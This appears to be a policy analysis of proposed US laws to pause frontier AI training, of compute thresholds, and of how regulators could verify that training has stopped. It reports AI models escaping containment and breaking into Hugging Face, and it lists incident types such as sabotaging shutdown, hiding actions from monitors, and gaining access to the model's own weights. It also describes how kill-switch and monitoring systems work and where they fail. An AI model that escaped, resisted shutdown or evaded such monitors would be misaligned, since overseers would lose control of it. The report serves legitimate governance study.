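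The second test, whether a model could disempower humanity, has a different problem. Regulators cannot safely let a model try, so they would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and companies would dispute the inference. The 10^25 threshold avoids both problems because an inspector can calculate a training run's compute from its size and length, although compute may be a poor guide to danger.

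### Whether the ban would cover the government

Sanders and Casar write in their summary that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. They do not mention federal agencies. If the bill's definitions do not expressly include agencies, this wording would probably leave the government free to continue. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. "Entity" is broader, and a judge might read it to include an agency, but the government would have a good argument that Congress must be clearer when it wants to restrict the armed forces.

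A private company that trains a model for the Pentagon is still a person or entity in the ordinary sense, so the ban would cover it unless Congress wrote an exemption. Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so the ban could affect much of the government's own research. It would be least likely to cover government employees who trained a model on government chips.

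The penalties also fit companies better than agencies. A court can dissolve a corporation but not the Navy. Prosecutors could in theory charge individual officials, but the prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which answers to the same president who might have ordered the training. The charter system, in Stan's account, applies to companies. A drafter could settle whether the bill covers federal agencies by defining "entity" to include every federal department and its contractors. Without such a definition, the displacement argument's second premise, that a ban would not bind the state's own work, is at least half right about this bill.

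### How long a new department would need

The pause would begin before the government had set up the new department meant to end it. At first the Justice Department would presumably have to enforce the ban, with the threat of prison but few inspectors who understood AI training. The length of the pause would also depend on how long it took to set up the new department.

A federal department can open quickly if it takes its staff from other agencies. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it officially opened two months later, mostly by absorbing 22 agencies. An AI department would have far fewer people to absorb and would have to compete for specialists with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

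The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, is a closer comparison because it had to write major new rules as well as hire staff. President Obama signed the law in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage-lending rules in January 2013. If an AI department took as long, companies could not train advanced models for two and a half years. It might be faster, because agencies can skip the usual public comment period when they have good cause, and because the AI companies, with their chips idle, would want the rules finished. Even so, expecting a working charter system within a year would be optimistic.

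"Fully staffed" is a strange condition, since large government departments almost always have vacancies and someone would have to decide how many were too many. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or delaying the rules, or end it within weeks by declaring a small office fully staffed and publishing lenient rules. Supporters who want one or two years for safety research might get them because government is slow, but the bill would not guarantee that anyone used the time well. A minimum length, or a list of safety results required before training resumed, would tie the pause more closely to its purpose.

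### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. A draft of the bill dated 13 July gives decision-making power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud market prices. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. The Kill Switch threshold is therefore several times higher than the superintelligence bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $17 million at the same rate. Measured in FLOP, the Kill Switch threshold would rise as computing became cheaper.

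A company is a "covered entity" if it operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it, and makes the technology available to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could therefore change these numbers.

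Covered companies would need the technical means to stop inference, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut a model down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such an incident occurs when a model does one of the following outside structured testing:

- It sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
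- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred. A credible warning would not be enough. Only the second type of incident requires a minimum amount of harm, so a model that hid its actions from a monitor could trigger an order even if it did no damage.

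The scope of the exception for testing could be disputed when a model escapes from a test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was running a structured test of their hacking ability, so it could have argued that the exception applied. The government could have replied that the draft defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as happening in a "controlled environment", and that the test was no longer controlled once the models escaped. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. A bill about loss of control ought to say whether the exception applies in such cases.

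#### What an order could stop

The company would have to carry out an emergency order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights, tell users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or other forensic work. The listed powers cover only inference and access, not training, so a developer could switch off the model and continue to train its successor.

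The Secretary might have some basis for a broader order. An order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that it could include others. When writing the shutdown rules, the Secretary must also consider limiting a model's "compute allocation", and the government could argue that this includes the chips used to train the model further. That argument might work for an existing model that had caused an incident, but it would be a strained basis for stopping an unrelated new run. Each order must be proportionate to an incident that has already happened, and a model that exists only as an unfinished training run has not caused one.

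Even a finished model might fall outside the bill if its developer used it only internally. The definition of a covered entity concerns technology that a company offers to others and earns money from. The company could argue that a secret research model meets neither requirement, even if the company's other products easily meet both.

#### Appeals and fines

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to petition the D.C. Circuit. In April, that court refused to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while the case continued. The draft doesn't limit how long an order can last or state a condition for lifting it.

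The maximum fine for disobeying the emergency provisions is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, the smallest covered company, with $500 million in relevant revenue, could lose the equivalent of a year's revenue in 25 days. The largest developers could keep paying for much longer. The draft contains no prison terms. The Secretary would have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine, although the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the law sooner.

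A state programme would generally fall outside the draft's definitions. A government laboratory that trained a model for its own use would not be selling access to it, let alone earning $500 million from it. The draft also exempts organisations that operate a model, or make it available, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A company that sold the Pentagon access to a model it hosted could still be covered, because the military would be its customer. The Secretary could widen the definitions by rule, and would have to consider capabilities relevant to national security when doing so. But Homeland Security seems very unlikely to use that power to shut down a Pentagon laboratory.

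The government could use this law without first building a new regulator, because CISA already exists. The draft gives CISA 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability, far less time than it has taken over its rules for reporting cyber incidents. Congress ordered those rules in March 2022. CISA took two years to publish a proposal, and in 2025 it postponed the final version to May 2026. The emergency power may not depend on the new rules, because the draft already contains working definitions. The Secretary could probably issue a first order soon after the bill became law, although a company might not yet have the controls needed to carry it out in an orderly way.

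### A moratorium on new data centres

In March Sanders introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal safety reviews, protections for workers and the environment, and community approval, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

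The official summary, *Section by Section* (2026), supports the case for a moratorium on new data centres by quoting industry leaders, including Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". Companies could still train in their existing data centres, so a dangerous run already under way when the moratorium passed could finish. The moratorium would limit the growth of computing power, which might considerably affect frontier development after a few years. Inspectors would find it easier to enforce than a training ban, because a construction site the size of several football pitches is hard to hide.

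Only another act of Congress could end this moratorium, so a divided Congress might leave it in force for years without deciding to.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November addresses how companies use a new model after training it. His essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a wider effort to pace development. The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

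He also wants the government to follow a well-defined administrative process when it blocks training or releases, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had good reason to ask for that after the Commerce Department's order in June gave it 90 minutes to act. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports letting the government block them but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because no one knows much about measuring a model's risk.

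Anthropic has voluntarily begun a milder version of such a pause. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

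The waiting period might provide much less time for safety work than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each wait slows progress less than a full stop of the same length would, because researchers keep using the previous, slightly weaker model, but the delays add up because every new generation has to wait.

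Lifland himself estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates are not independent, since both rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland assumed that the wait applied to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if a company could release its improvements in steps that were each too small to count as "significantly" more capable. He would prefer a longer wait, combined with a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

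David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes the general approach. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules in their own favour, often in ways that hurt smaller competitors. Responding to Amodei's first essay, in September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued for product liability to discipline the industry, without a system of government approval. In a CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

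The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they could discourage new competitors. The waiting period might help competitors if it applied only to models significantly better than anything already available, because it would slow the leader while companies behind it could catch up without waiting. If each company had to wait after every big improvement on its own last model, the rule would slow those trying to catch up too. A drafter who took Sacks's worry seriously would choose the first version.

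Amodei's November essay supports keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with safety rules, but says this is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is insufficient, because companies' incentives would still differ from the public's. A company cannot pay compensation larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter the worst disasters. Product liability is also poorly suited to a model that a company never sells.

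Mowshowitz doubts the larger strategy, however. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, a two-month wait with good evaluators would mostly help people better understand what they were failing to control.

### After the midterm elections

In November the Democrats won control of the next Congress, so they will help decide which bills reach a vote. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Wilkins reports that the superintelligence bill, now numbered H.R. 10538, is gaining support, though it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. Lieu, also a Democrat, criticised Republicans for letting the "AI industry run wild".

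Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committees start from the beginning. The data-centre bill has not moved since Sanders introduced it and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Another House bill, H.R. 9323, would also create a department for AI, and AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for it. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would have officials consider nationalisation among other options.

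A Democratic majority cannot impose a pause alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and until January 2029 Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) reported before the election that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

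China will probably be the hardest issue for undecided members. Casar says some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would start whether or not China joined. According to Out-Law News, the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

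## Deciding which training is banned

Most proposed limits on training, such as the 10^25 threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, are set in FLOP, although the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the usual reasons for basing the threshold on the number of operations used in training. Officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. But a developer has to plan a run's computation in advance. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, and the largest runs are so expensive that a high threshold affects only a few companies.

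The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would stop large training runs worldwide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit capability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. They also point to arms control, where numerical limits have prevented arguments that vaguer wording might have caused. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

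### Counting a run's operations

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's architecture, as in the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, 10^26 in 29 days and 10^27 in a little over nine months.

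An inspector can count the chips and look up their speed, but has to take the share of capacity used from the developer's logs. If a company reported 30 per cent when it had used 50, the calculated total of computation would be 40 per cent too low. An inspector who distrusted the logs could assume full capacity, which gives an upper limit, or check the result against the architecture-based estimate. The two methods use different records, so a company that cheated would have to falsify both consistently.

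The number format also matters. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as only half a 16-bit operation. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to a shorter format would not reduce the count.

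### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits on training compute. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a separate plan by Anthony Aguirre would both set it at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. *A Narrow Path* would also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, while Aguirre's plan would limit it to 10^20, roughly that of 100,000 H100s.

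| Limit | Who uses it | Models above the limit (estimated FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) and everything below |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; Al Ramiah and colleagues | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) and everything below |
| 10^26 | S. 2938, to define advanced AI | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and everything below |
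| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Probably Mythos 5 (1.3 × 10^27) |

The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and those in the middle two rows come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Many are rough. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the total, Epoch AI infers it from the model's test scores, and this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Mythos 5 is even less reliable because it comes from a forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*. The same figure would apply to Fable 5, its public counterpart.

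A limit of 10^27 operations would cover very few of the models released so far, and perhaps none, so companies could keep training models about as large as today's best. A limit of 10^26 would be stricter but could still miss a leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, used less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 therefore puts GPT-5 below 10^26.

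A ban at 10^25 FLOP would cover nearly all the leading American models since GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models above that level and could not rule out another 22. DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models when it came out in January 2025, would have been legal. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They admit that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous capabilities.

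Proposed thresholds have varied even more widely than the table shows. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an earlier treaty proposal, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, with a threshold of 10^21, a millionth of the limit in Miotti's later plan.

### What counts as training

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights through learning, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a model's practice against itself. Writing a better prompt does not count because it leaves the weights unchanged. The definition is clear enough for most cases, but developers would have strong reasons to look for the unclear ones.

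Suppose a company finished a 10^26 model the day before a 10^25 limit took effect. If the limit applied to each run separately, the company could keep improving the model in runs of 9 × 10^24. If it applied to the model's lifetime total, the company could not make even a small correction, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU uses a lifetime total for its 10^25 threshold. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties, not a ban.

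The EU has a looser test for a company that modifies someone else's model. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes that a modification is significant enough to create a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A ban with that test would let a company train Grok-3 further with up to about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15 times the EU's own threshold.

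Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of any model that existed before the treaty. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach this limit in about 42 minutes. Developers could still make modest corrections to their models. The limit would also apply to people who had downloaded published weights, though no government could stop them from running the model.

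Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a question, and the software trains it on the best. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on one takes about six. If the model writes eight answers of equal length and the software keeps one, the writing takes 16 FLOP per weight for every six used in training. A rule that counted only the computation used to adjust the weights would miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

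Distillation, or training on another model's answers, creates a similar gap. A model with a trillion active weights would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and training a smaller model with 100 billion weights on them would take another 6 × 10^23. The smaller model's training is under a 10^24 limit unless the compute used to write the tokens is counted too. The preamble to the EU's AI Act does count the generation of artificial training data towards the total. That works when one company owns both models, but it is much harder to apply when the developer collects the answers through ordinary paid accounts or buys them from someone who did.

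A company could also split a large run into smaller ones. Drafters can address the simplest version of this by writing the law to count all the runs that contribute to one set of weights as a single run. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also promise penalties for anyone who tries to "circumvent" the pause, though prosecutors would have to show that a company had split its work to avoid the pause.

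Separate experiments are a harder case, because only an idea may pass from one to the next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A quarter of that capacity could finish a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP about every 15 hours, or nearly 600 a year. A limit of 10^25 FLOP on each run would therefore leave a lot of room to discover more efficient methods.

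Models can also improve without any change to their weights, as reasoning models do when they work for longer at inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's threshold may miss these gains unless officials interpret "compute used for training" quite broadly. A limit on processing speed could cover inference too, but it might also restrict ordinary services with many users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if reaching dangerous capabilities through inference takes a lot of computation, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor.

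The hardest case is an AI agent that improves the training process. It might rewrite the code that prepares the data, run a hundred small experiments and keep the best result. The agent's own work is inference, and each experiment uses far less compute than any proposed limit. A compute threshold would therefore allow all of this work, even though it may be what most worries supporters of a pause.

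### Alternatives to counting compute

A law could ban models that show dangerous abilities in tests. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks existing tests aren't good enough for this. They often miss important capabilities, and nobody knows how to turn a score into a level of risk. Testing also requires an existing model, so a company can't determine from a test alone whether it may start a run.

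Tests are more useful once a run is under way. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and the treaty would let inspectors examine these copies and order a pause if they found something worrying. EU law also considers both compute and capabilities, and the Commission can place a model in the law's strictest category based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute. Caputo expects officials to rely mainly on the compute threshold in practice, since they have limited staff and need some way to decide which models to examine.

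Another option is to ban recursive self-improvement. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubts that anyone can define it well enough to enforce a ban. He distinguishes a system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process that produces further improvements. But he is not sure how to classify a coding agent that works on a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

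The difficulty of defining what counts is a strong objection to an outright ban on using AI to build its successors. A law that covered any AI contribution would prohibit the way the leading companies now write most of their code. If the law covered only systems that worked without human involvement, a company could evade the ban by having an engineer approve each change, perhaps without reading it.

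A regulator could avoid having to define banned training by controlling which models have access to a company's training code and research chips. Computers can log that access, and an inspector could check the logs. Amodei's proposed waiting period works roughly like this, but it applies only to "significantly more capable" models, so it still depends on measuring capability. Applying the wait to every new set of weights would be cruder but easier to enforce.

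Lorica thinks it is more practical to require an evaluation before a company uses a model to develop its successor, though he asks who would set the standard. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary customers might never discover what a model would do with a laboratory's research tools.

The broadest alternative is to restrict research. Under the draft treaty, an international body would prohibit some research and monitor the rest if it could make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

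Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the question reached the Court. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same issue and affect far more people, because the methods are already in wide use. Checking compliance would mean interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, which would be less effective if AI systems did most of the research.

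### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

The case for restricting research rests on the speed at which training becomes more efficient. Each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and better data. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is g, and a capability needs C FLOP today, the requirement after t years is C / g^t. It drops below a limit L when

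t = ln(C / L) / ln g

If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the limit is 10^25, C / L is 10. The compute needed then falls to the limit in ln 10 / ln g years, which is 2.1 years if g is 3 and about seven months if g is 60.

| Needed today | Limit | Time if g = 3 | Time if g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10^27 | 10^25 | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10^27 | 10^24 | 6.3 years | 20 months |

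Lowering the limit tenfold adds 2.1 years at the slow rate of progress but only seven months at the fast one. The rate of progress therefore matters more than the exact limit in the law, and is also less certain.

The top of the range probably overstates what would happen during a pause, because some of the apparent gain comes from copying. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that distillation and data labelling account for part of the efficiency of models such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. Developers under a ban could still copy the strongest existing models, but they would have no new, stronger ones to copy. They would also be unable to check whether a promising method still worked in a very large run.

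There are also reasons to expect faster progress. Researchers who could no longer train bigger models would have a strong incentive to work on efficiency, and AI agents could help them. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An advance of that size in the first month of a pause would use up most of a tenfold margin.

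A fixed limit is enough for a six-month pause. Efficiency would improve in that time by a factor of about 1.7 at the slow rate and 7.7 at the fast one. A run of 10^25 FLOP at the end of the pause would match a run of between 1.7 × 10^25 and 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, so a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would stay out of reach throughout. Congress could write the number into the law without restricting research.

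Over two years, a given amount of training compute would become 9 times as effective at the slow rate and 3,600 times as effective at the fast rate. At the slow rate, a regulator who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to lower a limit of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24. At the fast rate, a legal run of 10^25 FLOP in two years would match a run of 3.6 × 10^28 today, which is more than the 2 × 10^28 that *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* projects for a model in 2028. A fixed limit would then restrain almost nothing. The regulator would have to cut it to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in roughly two days. Banned runs could then be done in ordinary offices, and satellites may already miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

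A long pause would therefore need someone with the power to lower the limit often, by about 9 per cent a month at the slow rate and nearly 30 per cent at the fast one. The Sanders and Casar bill would let the new department's secretary change the limit. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. The procedure in S. 2938 is slower because, according to Congress Docket's *S. 2938*, Congress would have to approve an Energy Department rule before a different definition could replace the bill's 10^26 threshold.

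Regulators would also face pressure to raise the limit. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time so that they affect only a few frontier developers. Rising thresholds suit a reporting rule, because chips get cheaper and more companies cross any fixed line. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But raising the limit during a pause to spare smaller companies would legalise larger training runs while developers were also getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

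Lowering the limit eventually stops working, because the permitted runs become too small to police. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than "a few months". At the slow rate of progress, a generous margin might delay that need for several years. But a government could not know the rate in advance, and if it waited until small runs had become dangerous, the methods that made them dangerous would already be public.

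## Checking that known developers have stopped

Suppose Congress has banned training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and an official sends a stop order to a company in the middle of one. The company trains at a declared site, a data centre whose existence and owner the regulator knows, and serves its customers from the same building. Finding hidden sites is a separate problem. The official must make sure the run stops and stays stopped for months, while thousands of identical chips nearby are still used for permitted computing.

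### The first hours

A pause order has to reach someone who can carry it out. A regulator would need contacts on duty day and night at every developer and at the cloud company that owns the machines. The cloud company can cut off a job if the developer doesn't answer. The order should also tell both companies to keep their records so that inspectors can compare them later.

Stopping a run is technically easy. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the running averages that the software uses to adjust them. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 14 terabytes, and a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second can save it in under two and a half minutes. The company can restart from the checkpoint when the pause ends, so it loses almost no work by obeying at once.

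Even so, a stop can fail at a company that wants it to work. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an unreleased model on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The model found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and another two and a half hours passed before a person halted the run.

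OpenAI has since built a faster system, which its *Control Room* describes as a central switch that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software checks whether a job still has permission each time it requests output from a model, and blocks the request if the monitoring system has flagged the job. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all such requests until the service returns.

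This should work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write answers before the software can train on them. But in the first stage of training, the software feeds the model stored text and doesn't need it to write anything. Blocking output might not stop such a run, so a regulator should not assume that the 35-second figure applies to all training.

In a pause of several months, a delay of a few hours hardly matters, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in three hours, which is 4 per cent of a 10^25 limit. A delay matters far more when a model is breaking into someone else's computers.

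### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and both pauses are evidence of what a willing company can do. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each one to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

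The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). A leading developer can evidently pause most of its frontier work at short notice and then restart it.

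An unwilling company might not do the same. OpenAI decided which of its models counted as the most capable, whether it had fixed the security gap and when to resume. The public learned of the wider pause from the company several days after the incident, and could not have seen it begin. Control Room tracks the jobs that OpenAI's engineers have connected to it, and those engineers answer to OpenAI's managers. Control Room will not run after tampering, which protects well against a fault or a misbehaving model but much less well against an employer that controls the whole system.

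OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, because one of its models had just escaped and a second escape could have been far worse. A company that thought the order was foolish, or suspected its rivals of cheating, would be just as able to stop but would have less reason to.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". If a law required such documents and also covered the first stage of training, officials would have a list of large runs before they needed to stop one.

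### Sealing the weights

Over the next few days, the regulator has to decide what to do with the unfinished model. Deleting it would destroy work that the company may lawfully resume later, and Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to an outsider that every copy was gone. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Sealing the weights is more practical. After the July break-in, OpenAI encrypted the research prototype involved and withdrew researchers' access to it. Under a mandated pause, the company and the regulator could each hold part of the key, so that neither could decrypt the weights alone. An inspector could also record the encrypted file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A matching hash at the end of the pause would show that nobody had trained the sealed copy. Someone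 could still train another copy, so inspectors would also have to check the chips.

The company should also confirm in writing that it has stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests a similar measure for research bans, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign statements. Scher takes the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires American chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. He thinks signed statements would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Employees would at least have a strong personal reason to refuse to sign a false statement.

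On their first visit, inspectors would count the chips, check the total against purchase records and compare the company's list of jobs with what the machines were doing. Electricity meters would help reveal undeclared work, because a busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one roughly a tenth of that. If 5,000 supposedly idle chips were working, the site would use about three megawatts more than it should.

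### Telling inference from training

A power meter shows that a chip is busy, but the chip may be in use to answer customers' questions, which the order allows. Several other methods could help inspectors distinguish this use from training.

#### Power and network patterns

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly combine their corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every correction is about two terabytes. A group of chips that serves customers sends out mostly text, at a few kilobytes an answer, and exchanges little data with neighbouring groups. Customer demand also tends to rise and fall with the working day, while a training run can draw heavy power around the clock for weeks. Inspectors can measure network traffic and power use without reading the company's code or its customers' messages.

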